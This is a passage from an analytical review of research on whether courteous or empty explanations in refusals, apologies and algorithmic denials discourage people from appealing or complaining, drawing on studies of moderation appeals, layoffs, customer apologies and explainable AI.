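Surveys of social media users fit this account. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people after platforms had acted against their posts or accounts. According to Lyons and colleagues' summary, 230 of them appealed and 245 did not. Some of the 245 didn't know how to appeal, and some didn't expect an answer. Complaints from those who did appeal suggest that this pessimism was reasonable. They said platforms told them they could appeal but didn't explain how, never replied or never resolved the matter, and didn't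 let them reach a human.

An earlier report that West co-wrote, *Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender and colleagues, 2016), gives more detail on a smaller group of 161 people who had reported removals or suspensions to a campaign website. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Onlinecensorship.org launches first report*, says that 53% didn't appeal, and that half of those said they didn't know how. Platforms restored content or accounts in only four cases, and almost fifty people reported getting no response. One user called the process "futile and pointless". Some of the people who didn't appeal had no formal way to do so, because at the time Facebook and Instagram accepted appeals only when they had removed a whole profile or page. At least one man didn't appeal because he realized that his post, an anatomical picture of a naked couple, broke the rules.

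Nobody in these accounts cites a kind message as a reason for not appealing, but this is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems. Someone reassured by a kind message may believe that the decision was fair, and wouldn't name the kindness as a cause. They would also be unlikely to report their case to a website about censorship. The surveys show that ignorance and pessimism are common among people who feel wronged, but they can't measure the effect of tone because they didn't compare people who received the same decision in different words.

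People may not appeal because nobody told them about the decision or about the services that handle disputes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found that platforms increasingly offered appeals, but that very few fully committed to telling users when they had removed something. In Europe, users can also take disputes to independent bodies, and platforms must tell them so. Yet one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, calls these services "Europe's best-kept-secret" in *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, published by TechBuzz Ireland, though the centre has an obvious interest in more publicity.

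The second group also has an answer to the worry that an empty chance to speak will placate people. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on appeals against automated moderation. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than participants who had no appeal. In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, students who could comment after a final decision rated the procedure as fairer. But those students spoke to a man who listened and answered calmly, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues' participants wrote appeals in imaginary cases that could only end badly. It remains unclear whether people would respond to a responsive chatbot as the students did to the man or as the participants did to the written appeals.

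### What five minutes of effort did

Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024), in *AppealMod*, directly tested the effect of effort in a field experiment on r/pics, a Reddit community of over 29 million users. Volunteer moderators ban people who break the rules, and banned users can appeal by sending a message. For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly split users who appealed into two groups. One group's messages went straight to the moderators, as usual. For the other group, a bot replied with a link to a form and hid the appeal until the user completed it.

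The form asked users to copy the reason for their ban, put the rule in their own words, describe what they had done, and say how they might behave differently. They also had to identify which of five comments the community would allow. Those who finished typically took just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
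| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

311 people, or 70% of those who had to fill in the form, abandoned their appeals. The number of successful appeals hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.547). The form seems to have put off mainly people who would have lost anyway. To check this, Atreja and colleagues trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the first message. When the predicted chance was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a user would finish the form were 40% higher. Only 9% of users whose first message was toxic finished it, compared with 33% of the others.

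This is strong evidence that effort matters. Moderators had banned these people, who cared enough to write in, but a five-minute form still stopped most of them. An organization that wanted fewer challenges could add a form, and would have little need to make its language more sympathetic.

The form's effect on outcomes is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from 5.5 percentage points lower with the form to 2.5 points higher. Since 11% of appeals succeeded under the usual process, the form could have eliminated nearly half of the successful ones without the experiment detecting it. Moderators also said the answers gave them useful context, so the form may have made the remaining appeals more persuasive. Extra successes among people who finished the form could then hide losses among those who didn't.

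Atreja and colleagues write in their discussion that the users who gave up were either insincere or toxic. Yet by their main measure of toxicity, 259 of the 311 had not sent a toxic first message. The researchers acknowledge that some may have struggled with a form in English, and a person who struggles to write an appeal can still have a strong case.

More importantly, moderators on r/pics often lifted a ban on appeal because the user understood the rules and promised to follow them, which is closer to a pardon than to the correction of an error. Someone banned by mistake would have trouble saying how she would behave differently. The woman with the payslip would face the same problem if her lender's review form asked what she had learned from the refusal.

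In the pilot study, 11 of the 34 users who completed an early version of the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the reason was in the message they had received. The researchers therefore made later users copy out the reason. Written reasons help only people who read them, and a long, friendly opening could make the reason easier to miss.

### Evidence that would decide between the views

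Counting appeals cannot refute the claim that people deserve respectful explanations, but researchers can test the claim that such explanations equip people to object. That second claim depends on courteous notices also giving usable reasons, and the official credit templates show that a notice can have one without the other. Researchers could collect several thousand real refusals and have one group of readers rate the warmth of each. A second group would read copies with the greetings and sympathy removed, and record whether the recipient could check any stated fact and whether the notice included a way to seek review. If warm notices generally contained fewer checkable facts, those who defend courtesy on grounds of dignity would have to side with the critics against most of the courtesy that people actually receive.

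The second group of defenders needs an experiment to show that tone doesn't matter. A lender would send wrongly refused applicants the same reasons, deadline and form, in a warm or a plain version chosen at random, and count the requests for review. The researchers shouldn't adjust the results for how likely applicants thought they were to win, because tone may affect appeals by changing that belief. "We looked at your application with real care" could lower *p* in the calculation above, and "we want to put mistakes right" could raise it. They should also repeat the comparison with letters that give no reasons, where applicants have little but the tone to go on.

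Such a test would have to be large for a null result to be informative. If 10% of wrongly refused applicants normally ask for a review, about 430 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. Detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 per version. The AppealMod experiment had about 440 people in each group, which was enough to detect the huge effect of a form on how many people persisted. An experiment of that size would probably not detect the effect of a courteous sentence that prevented one in ten valid challenges.

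## Whether courtesy from human decision-makers reduces claims and complaints

There appears to be no experiment of that kind with refusal letters. But researchers have counted lawsuits, thefts, resignations and withdrawn complaints after employers, sellers and others gave people bad news with varying degrees of consideration, and some researchers varied the wording themselves.

### Lawsuits by dismissed workers

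The figures that best suit critics of courtesy come from a study of nearly 1,000 dismissed workers by Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans (2000). Brockner (2006), in *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair*, reports that 1% of those who felt they had received a lot of process fairness filed a wrongful termination lawsuit, compared with 17% of those who felt they had received little. At the 1988 cost of $80,000 to defend a case, the difference gives an expected saving of $1.28 million for every 100 people dismissed. Brockner concludes that showing genuine concern costs an employer far less than failing to show it.

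The calculation assumes that better treatment would have made the second group act like the first, which the data can't show. The workers described their treatment from memory, and someone who has gone over her dismissal with a lawyer may remember more slights than someone who found a new job the next week.

Employers who treat people considerately may also wrongly dismiss fewer of them. Suppose half of all workers with a valid claim sue, regardless of how their managers behaved, and nobody else does. If 2% of the well-treated workers and 34% of the badly treated ones had a valid claim, the lawsuit rates would be exactly 1% and 17%, even though courtesy had no effect on whether workers sued. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but ruling this one out would require knowing which dismissals were wrong.

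A manager's coldness may even be a sign that the case for dismissal is weak. Richter, Koenig and Schieren note that people who carry out layoffs tend to distance themselves, physically and emotionally, from the employees losing their jobs. A manager who privately doubts that a dismissal is justified might keep even more distance, and the employee might sue because of the dismissal itself rather than the manager's coldness.

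Following people over time helps with some of these problems. *Perceived fairness of layoffs among individuals who have been laid off*, a longitudinal study, separately examined how the employer's explanation, the scope for correcting the decision and severance pay affected people's feelings afterwards, including whether they wanted to take the employer to court. It found that the explanation was important. Brockner's "process fairness" combines explanation and the chance of correction with courtesy, so even if it did prevent lawsuits, the effect might come from either of the first two rather than from courtesy.

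### A pay cut announced in two ways

An earlier study by Greenberg, one of Lind's co-authors, was closer to an experiment. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) examined a manufacturer in the American Midwest that had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying people off, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg randomly chose which announcement of the pay cut each plant would get.

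At one plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, approximately. The president said the pay cut would apply to everyone, showed charts of the company's cash flow and spent about an hour on questions, expressing regret with each answer. At a second plant, a vice president took about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, called such cuts "an unfortunate fact of life" and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. A third plant did not cut pay.

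Each week, staff from headquarters who didn't know the hypothesis measured how much of the inventory had gone missing without a legitimate reason.

| During the ten weeks | Long, regretful explanation | Brief announcement | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory missing | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rated fairness of pay (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after it. The ratings may understate the harm done by the brief announcement, since they come only from workers who stayed and answered every questionnaire. The 12 of 52 workers who resigned were presumably among the angriest.

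The study can't show that the regret made the difference, because the president also gave more information, held a higher rank and stayed much longer. Greenberg showed recordings of the meetings to 112 students, and virtually all of them agreed that the president had given more information and shown more remorse. Greenberg also acknowledges that any unnoticed difference between the plants could have affected the result, because each kind of announcement was made at only one plant.

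Theft is also a poor proxy for challenging a decision. The company needed to save money and cut everyone's pay alike, so the workers had no mistake to appeal against. Explaining the cut better seems to have reduced retaliation against a decision that was hard but not wrong, which even a critic of courtesy might welcome.

Greenberg later separated some of these factors in a 1993 laboratory experiment. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe it, participants did clerical work for fair or unfair pay, and Greenberg independently varied how valid the method for judging their work was and how sensitively the experimenter treated them. Participants could then take money that wasn't theirs. Unfair pay led to the most theft when the method was poor, and the same was true when the treatment was insensitive. This is the best evidence that considerate treatment can affect how people act on a grievance, regardless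 of the quality of the procedure.

The effect of courtesy doesn't always show up outside the laboratory. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed workers at 18 fast food restaurants with a theft problem. Procedural fairness helped explain how much theft the workers observed, but interactional justice, which covers how managers treat and inform people, did not.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld drew on the 1993 experiment, among other studies, to find that a fair process matters most when the outcome is bad. They found this pattern in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples as well as American ones. It also means that when the process seems fair, people's reactions depend less on what they got, so those who lost respond more like those who won. This is convenient for an organization that has to refuse many people.

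But their review compares good and bad outcomes, not correct and mistaken decisions. Most of the studies measured attitudes, such as trust in management or commitment to an employer, and only a few measured behavior. The review also describes in detail only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so it is a better guide to where the pattern occurs than to how often it is absent.

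### Apologies to customers

Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, worked with a company that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the German eBay site. At the time, buyers could agree to withdraw a bad review. Between November 2007 and April 2008, the company asked all 632 customers who had left neutral or negative reviews to withdraw them. It randomly assigned these customers to receive an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. Their average purchase had cost about €23.

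Of those who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their reviews, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. Customers who had paid more for their purchase were less likely to withdraw their reviews for money, but the price did not significantly change the effect of the apology. The customers did not know they were in an experiment.

Of all the studies of human courtesy, this one looks most like a case of courtesy suppressing complaints. Customers withdrew complaints about real disappointments, such as late deliveries, in return for a short apology that cost the seller nothing. But the experiment had no group that received a plain request, without an apology or money. If 45% of customers would have agreed to a plain request, the apology had no effect and the offer of money made customers less likely to agree.

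The apology email also gave a reason for the problem. In the example Abeler and colleagues print, the seller says that the manufacturer sent the wrong goods and that the seller had "no direct influence on the delivery time". The researchers included a reason so that customers wouldn't take the apology as an admission of guilt. In the terms used here, the email was a partial apology with an excuse, while the emails offering money contained neither. The excuse could have persuaded customers that the seller didn't deserve a bad review, and if it was true, some of them were right to change their minds.

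A much larger experiment found almost no benefit from apologies alone. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had taken much longer than the app estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour later, some riders received one of three apologies by email, with or without a $5 coupon. Others received only the coupon, and a control group received nothing.

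Riders who received an apology without a coupon spent an average of $45.75 over the next week, compared with $45.42 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for small differences between the groups, the apologies had no statistically significant effect. Over 84 days, riders who had received one of the three apologies spent between 0.6% and 1.4% less than the control group, and this difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the three messages. In the first week, riders who received the basic apology with a coupon spent about 1.5% more than the control group, as did riders who received only the coupon. A separate experiment at Via, another ride company, also found no significant effect of an apology without a coupon.

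Halperin and colleagues designed the experiment around a theory of why cheap apologies might fail. Customers can't directly observe whether a company is trustworthy, so they judge it by its service and by whether it apologizes. A company gains from apologizing if the profit from keeping a customer, multiplied by how much the apology raises the chance that she stays, exceeds the cost of the apology. If apologizing costs nothing, trustworthy and untrustworthy companies will both do it, so customers learn nothing from an apology and are no more likely to stay. By this reasoning, an apology that a language model writes for a fraction of a cent should have little effect once customers know that a model wrote it.

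The theory also predicts that apologies can backfire if customers take them as promises. Among riders who had three late trips during the experiment, those who received a third apology with a coupon spent less afterwards than those who had received only two. A lender that apologizes each time its software misreads the same applicant's payslip might see a similar reaction.

Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those on eBay. Withdrawing a review costs the customer almost nothing, whereas taking another ride costs money. The eBay seller also offered cash in exchange for the withdrawal, which may have looked like a bribe, while Uber's coupon was a gift. Another possible reason is that riders did not read the apologies carefully, since only about 30% opened the emails, though the subject lines gave the gist.

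The two experiments also measured different things. A dissatisfied customer can complain or leave, and spending records show only whether she leaves. An apology might stop riders from complaining to customer service even as they start using a competitor. Uber could probably have checked for this, because the researchers balanced the groups using the number of support tickets that riders had filed *before* the experiment. But the outcomes they report are spending, trips and tips, so the largest experiment on apologies doesn't show whether apologies reduce complaints.

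### Full and partial apologies after an injury

Neither the eBay seller nor Uber offered much of a full apology, though one of Uber's messages said the poor estimate was "our fault". Robbennolt, a law professor and psychologist, has compared full and partial apologies in disputes where accepting responsibility could be expensive. According to the Illinois News Bureau, she asked more than 550 people to respond to apologies in a hypothetical injury case. People generally demanded less money when they received an apology, and apologies that accepted fault had more effect than those that only expressed sympathy.

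Robbennolt (2006), in *Apologies and Settlement Levers*, examined how apologies affect settlement levers, the figures that guide a person's negotiations, such as the amount she hopes for, the amount she considers fair or the lowest amount she would accept. An apology can lower these figures and change how she sees the offender. The injured person may still bring a claim but settle it for less, and a count of claims would not show that loss.

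Lawyers react in the opposite way. Robbennolt (2024), in *Apologies and Law*, reports that American lawyers who evaluated an apology to a client tended to raise all three figures, perhaps because they saw it as an admission. A full apology therefore makes an injured person more willing to settle and gives her lawyer a better case. Someone without a lawyer, like the loan applicant, would become more willing to settle but have no lawyer to use the apology on her behalf.

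In the same review, Robbennolt cites evidence that a failure to apologize can motivate people to take legal action, and that an apology may make them less inclined to turn to lawyers. She also explains that, besides money, claimants often want to find out what happened, hear somebody accept responsibility and know that it won't happen again. A good apology can provide all of this. A claimant who drops her case after getting what she wanted from it has not been fobbed off, even if the defendant also saves money. But the woman with the payslip wants a car, which an apology can't provide.

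Many American hospitals have adopted programs in which they investigate what went wrong, tell the patient, and, if the care fell below the proper standard, apologize and offer compensation. Robbennolt says case studies have found that claims, legal costs and the time taken to resolve cases either fell or did not change, although rigorous evaluation is still developing. These patients receive the facts and an offer of money along with the apology, so a fall in claims may mean that fewer of them still need to claim. A similar question arises with the phone calls Dutch officials make to people who have filed objections.

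Full apologies are uncommon when an admission could be costly. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to ask for more admissions from companies and people it had accused of wrongdoing. Robbennolt and Winship found that only about 3% of the cases it filed ended in a settlement with an admission, and even fewer ended in a settlement with an apology. Organizations are therefore more likely to use partial apologies, which have weaker effects on claimants.

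### Laws that protect apologies

Several US states have tried to reduce the legal risk of apologizing. In California, courts can't treat a driver's "I'm sorry you were hurt" after an accident as evidence of liability, but they can use an added admission of fault. A Colorado law from 2003 also protects admissions of fault by health-care providers. Supporters expected doctors to apologize more, which would make patients more willing to settle.

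In malpractice cases, however, *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) cites work by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), and a later study by McMichael, as evidence that apology laws lead to fewer out-of-court settlements and more trials. Laws that encourage apologies should have had the opposite effect if apologies simply calmed patients.

One possible reason is that the protection makes apologies less convincing, because a doctor no longer risks a lawsuit by saying sorry if the apology can't come up in court. In the model Halperin and colleagues used, the law lowers κ and the apology loses some of its value as a signal. *Why do apology laws fail* also uses a signaling model, in which the laws encourage settlement as intended but also have an unintended effect.

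A patient may also learn from an apology that there is something to complain about. Someone who wakes from an operation in pain may assume the pain is normal until the surgeon says, "I'm so sorry about what happened." In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the apology helps the patient with naming. If the law keeps the surgeon's words out of court, the patient may need a lawyer and a formal claim to establish what went wrong. This could explain some of the additional trials, but it is conjecture, because comparing claims under different laws doesn't show what any doctor said to a patient.

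### Polite messages that made people less accepting

Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004), in *When social accounts backfire*, directly tested whether courteous words make people accept an unfair result. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Everyone in the comparison received a low offer. Some first received a polite message or an apology, while others received no message.

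The messages made participants see the offer as less fair, accept it less often, and punish the other player more. Further analysis linked these reactions to a suspicion that the message was an attempt to manipulate them.

Unlike most of the others, this experiment kept the unfair offer the same and changed only the words around it. Polite wording made participants more likely to reject the offer. But they could see how low it was, and they could reject it immediately, without filling in a form or waiting for a reply. A polite message invites suspicion when it comes with an obviously unfair number, but it might not when it comes with "we can't offer you a loan right now", because the applicant has no number to compare it with.

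The words also came before the offer, which matters because an apology is harder to believe when the speaker could still choose not to do what they are apologizing for. The Uber riders and eBay customers had already had their bad experience when the company apologized, so the apology could look like regret. A refusal letter falls in between, since the lender has already decided but the applicant learns of the decision and the regret at the same time.

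### Excuses and justifications

People who apologize often give a reason that shifts blame, either an excuse or a justification. Someone who gives an excuse denies full responsibility by saying that they had no choice or that somebody else caused the problem. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but says that the decision was right, usually because it served a good purpose.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined results from 54 independent samples. They found that explanations strongly affected both how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Excuses worked better than justifications, and explanations made more difference after unfavorable outcomes.

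The meta-analysis draws on Folger and Cropanzano's fairness theory, which offers a reason for the first of these results. In this theory, people blame a decision-maker if they think they *would* have been better off under a different decision, and that the decision-maker *could* and *should* have made it. An excuse counters the second belief and a justification the third. People told "we had no choice" have little to argue about, whereas people told "we had good reasons" can disagree with the reasons. *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*, by Brockner, Fishman and colleagues, supports the general idea. In three studies, the fairness of the process influenced how responsible people held an authority for the outcome, and in two of them those judgments helped explain how employees reacted to bad outcomes.

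The lender could offer an excuse, such as "The rules of the bank that funds our loans left us no choice," or a justification, such as "We turn down some applications to protect customers from debts they can't afford." Neither sentence would help the applicant discover the misread date. The excuse would also be false, because the rules required the lender to accept her payslip. Yet if the meta-analysis's findings carry over to refusal letters, the excuse would soothe her more than the justification. A lender that chose whichever wording drew fewer complaints could end up blaming rules or partners that had nothing to do with the refusal.

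However, the study *Explanations* found that after service failures, companies' apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications or referential accounts (which point out that others fared worse), but only when customers considered the explanation to be of high quality. A vague excuse may therefore achieve little, though customers may think well of an explanation even if it is false.

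The meta-analysis is a limited guide to appeals because retaliating or withdrawing from a relationship is different from asking for a review. An explanation could easily make people less vengeful and more likely to appeal, especially if it mentions a fact they can check. It is also uncertain how well the results apply outside the laboratory. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) still listed this among the open questions about job applicants, whose situation is close to that of people refused a loan.

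### Wrongs that people already knew about

The effect of courtesy varies across these studies. There is good evidence that a long, regretful explanation reduces retaliation. In the plants Greenberg studied, the rise in theft during a pay cut was about 60% smaller where the president had explained the cut this way, though much of the difference probably came from the explanation rather than the regret. Customers were about 24 percentage points more likely to withdraw a complaint, which took a few clicks, in return for an apology with an excuse than for cash. An apology alone hardly mattered when responding cost people money, as taking another ride did. Full apologies made injured people more willing to settle in hypothetical cases, but legal protection for apologies seems to have led to more trials. Polite words before a plainly unfair offer made people more likely to reject it.

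In almost all of these studies, people knew what had happened to them. The workers knew they had lost their jobs or 15% of their pay, the riders knew they were late, and the players in the ultimatum game could see how the money was split. Courtesy could change whom they blamed or what they did about it, but it could not hide an injury they already knew about. The studies therefore provide evidence about blaming and claiming, but very little about naming, the step at which the loan applicant is most likely to drop out.

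Medical patients are the main exception, because they often can't tell a mistake from bad luck, and an apology may be the first sign of a mistake. The loan applicant is in much the same position, except that "we're so sorry that we can't offer you a loan" expresses regret about the refusal without suggesting that anyone made a mistake.

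## Whether the same happens when an algorithm refuses

When a platform's software blocks a payment, the customer is often as poorly informed as the loan applicant. She knows the purchase failed, but not whether the software applied its rule correctly. A field experiment with such customers comes closer to showing that kind wording reduces challenges than the studies of human decision-makers do, although its wording was not an apology.

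### A sentence about customers' well-being

Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020), in *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, worked with a company whose algorithm checked whether online buyers had enough money in their accounts. Members of the team describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*. The experiment covered 16,399 blocked purchases averaging about $164. The standard notice said that the company blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". The researchers added this sentence to every seventh notice: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

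Customers who saw the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact customer support. Support staff also closed this group's inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average, and the share of customers who completed their purchases did not fall.

The size of the effect is unclear. According to INSEAD Knowledge, "every single one" of the customers who received the standard notice contacted support. The article doesn't explain this, and it would be extraordinary, since only about half of the social media users in West's survey appealed. Perhaps the team treated contacts under the standard notice as 100% and reported the other group's contacts as a percentage of that. This would fit *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, a Marketing Science Institute webinar summary, which describes the result as a significant reduction in customer service calls.

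The sentence probably prevented between 2 and 7 contacts with support per 100 refusals. The 7.4% reduction is relative, so the number prevented depends on how many customers normally contact support. If all of them did, the sentence prevented about 7 contacts per 100 refusals. If only a tenth did, the rate would fall from 10% to 9.3%, which a sample of this size couldn't distinguish from chance. Assuming at most one contact per refusal, the reduction would be statistically significant only if at least a quarter of customers normally got in touch. At a quarter, the sentence would have prevented about 2 contacts per 100 refusals.

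The added sentence is a purpose explanation, because it gives the rule's purpose and not how the rule produced this refusal. It is warm because it presents that purpose as concern for the customer, but it expresses no regret, so it isn't even a partial apology. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warmth from the effect of the purpose, because no group read a purpose stated without warmth, such as "Company blocks such purchases to avoid unpaid bills."

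The main purpose may have been to avoid unpaid bills. The algorithm let some "elite users" buy without enough money in their accounts if their past purchases suggested that they would top up promptly. This exception fits the goal of securing payment better than the goal of protecting customers from spending money they don't have.

One notice in the experiment was slightly longer than the other, but both were uninformative because neither mentioned the account balance. Telling customers "Your balance was $20 short" might have reduced contacts even more, by giving them the answer they would have asked for.

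Contacting support counts as a challenge if the customer wants somebody to check or lift the block. The experiment changed only the wording, not the decisions, so it meets most of the conditions for showing suppression. But it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. Most of the customers who didn't contact support may have been short of money, in which case the sentence saved them a pointless call.

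The steady rate of completed purchases is mildly reassuring, but it couldn't have revealed whether the extra sentence stopped a few customers from getting mistaken blocks corrected. If 2% of the blocks were mistakes, about 47 of the roughly 2,340 customers who saw the sentence would have had a valid challenge. If the sentence kept 7.4% of them from making it, that would be three or four people, far too few to change the completion rate noticeably.

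The faster handling of inquiries is also ambiguous. INSEAD Knowledge takes it as a sign that the explanation made customers' negative emotions more manageable. Calmer customers might explain their problem more clearly. But they might also accept the first answer and give up, or customers with the most complicated cases might have stopped calling.

### Purpose and mechanism

The team's follow-up experiments compared purpose explanations with mechanism explanations, which describe how an algorithm reached its result. In one, participants took a visual perception test online. Some of those who failed learned where they had gone wrong, some read a general statement of purpose, and others got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who had learned where they went wrong were more likely to do so than either of the other groups, and were more satisfied. When nobody could retake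 it, purpose and mechanism explanations were equally satisfying, and both were more satisfying than no explanation.

So how much people value a real reason in a refusal notice may depend on whether they know they can use it. If a lender doesn't mention a review, the applicant has no obvious use for the fact that her payslip seemed too old, and a statement about responsible lending could satisfy her just as much. If the lender does mention a review, she should notice that the statement gives her nothing to use in one. Telling people they can appeal might therefore make them more critical of empty explanations. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because its form of recourse was retaking a test, and nobody could argue that the algorithm had marked a correct answer wrong.

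In another experiment, participants unexpectedly got extra questions at the end of the test. Some got no explanation, and others read that the questions served the researchers' scientific aims. A third group read that the researchers had singled out certain participants to get more work from them without more pay. Participants preferred the scientific explanation to the exploitative one, but they found even the exploitative one more satisfying than no explanation. Giving a purpose can therefore help even when the purpose is unkind, though a kind or fair one seems to help more. This makes it a little less likely that the e-commerce result came from warmth alone.

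In the last experiment, everyone read why there was extra work. One group read nothing more, a second also read a clear account of how the algorithm had chosen people for the work, and a third read that the choice came from "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". The black-box group was the least satisfied and rated its treatment the least fair. The group that read only the reason for the work was as satisfied as the group that also read how the algorithm worked. A company that can't explain its algorithm would therefore get better ratings by not saying so.

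Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an even stronger result in *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*. In three experiments, customers were generally less satisfied when an AI rejected them than when a human did, because they tended to blame the AI more. Explaining why the company had made the decision reduced this difference more than explaining how it was made. The experiments didn't measure complaints, but if people blame an AI more, they should be more willing to complain about it, and explaining why the decision was made would then make them somewhat less willing.

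Tomaino and his co-authors recognize the danger, writing in INSEAD Knowledge that their findings might offer "less forthcoming firms a transparency workaround" but could also give companies more flexible ways to be transparent. In the abstract of the paper's 2022 version, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues acknowledge that purpose explanations leave out information that might help customers reverse a refusal. An earlier abstract of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* notes that people consider such explanations fair even though an algorithm with a fair goal may use an unfair mechanism, and suggests that regulators could teach consumers about this gap.

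Such teaching would have limited value for the woman with the payslip. She could learn to distrust "We turn down applications like yours to protect our customers' financial well-being" and still not know that the software had misread a date. The argument that purpose explanations are a flexible kind of transparency is most convincing when a refusal is correct and final, because knowing how the software reached its decision would not help her. She needs that information when the refusal is a mistake.

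### Explanations without content

A purpose explanation at least gives some information about the rule. Psychologists call explanations that give none "placebic". The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the results. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

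Eiband and colleagues wanted to know whether software could get the same benefit. They quote Weller's worry that companies might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. Ten got no explanations. Another ten read empty ones, such as that the app needed their mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten read real explanations of how the app would use these details.

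People who read the empty explanations reported trusting and understanding the app about as much as those who read the real ones. They also generally reported more trust than those who read none. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose it, while none of the ten without explanations did. The empty explanations may therefore have persuaded some people to disregard what they knew about her tastes. But with so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), and all 30 had a background in IT.

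A larger experiment shows that satisfaction can hide a lack of understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security. During practice, a third got no explanations. Another third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The rest got useful ones, such as that somebody with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

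Participants given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. The groups given useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. A lender that asks refused applicants to rate its explanations could therefore get the same score whether or not the explanations would help anyone find a mistake.

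One reason to doubt that empty explanations would keep many people from appealing a refused loan is that the stakes are higher. Shymanski and colleagues point out that in the photocopier research, people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences but paid more attention to the content when they had reason to. A $6,000 loan matters much more than a short wait. The blocked purchases in the e-commerce experiment were somewhere in between, and a result for a $164 purchase may not hold for a mortgage or a disability benefit.

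The other reason is that machines may not benefit from empty explanations as people do. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu in which such explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when readers thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. In another, by Lee and colleagues, empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs were winners or losers of the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it offered plausible but bogus explanations than when it offered none.

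The apparent conflict between these findings and the e-commerce experiment may come from the wording of the experiment's notices, which said that "Company" had blocked the purchase and did not mention an algorithm. Some customers may have imagined an employee looking at their account. If so, the same sentence might work less well in a notice that also disclosed the automated decision, as the plain refusal message at the start does.

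### The wish to contest a refused loan

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) comes closer to addressing valid challenges, because some of the refusals in its experiment were plainly wrong. John-Mathews asked 800 members of a consumer panel to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. For half of them, the algorithm took the applicant's sex into account. John-Mathews based this scenario on the data of a woman whom the algorithm refused but would have accepted if she had been a man.

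Each group of 100 people saw a different combination of refusal and explanation. Some groups got no explanation, some saw a table of points for each characteristic, and some saw a chart of how much each characteristic had counted. The rest read "what if" explanations, which gave the loan amount or duration that would have led to approval. Participants rated their wish to contest the decision from −2 to 2 and could comment freely. The results for the sexist refusal were as follows.

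| Explanation | Critical comments | "Claim rate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Table of points | 51% | 55% |
| Chart of influences | 55% | 66% |
| "What if" | 38% | 37% |

People who read "what if" explanations made significantly fewer critical comments than people with no explanation (*p* = 0.016). Their wish to contest was also lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.1). The "claim rate" figures are more likely average ratings of 0.58 and 0.37 on the scale from −2 to 2 than percentages of people, because *p* would be about 0.003 if 58 people in one group of 100 and 37 in another had wanted to contest. The experiment therefore probably doesn't show what share of people wanted to object.

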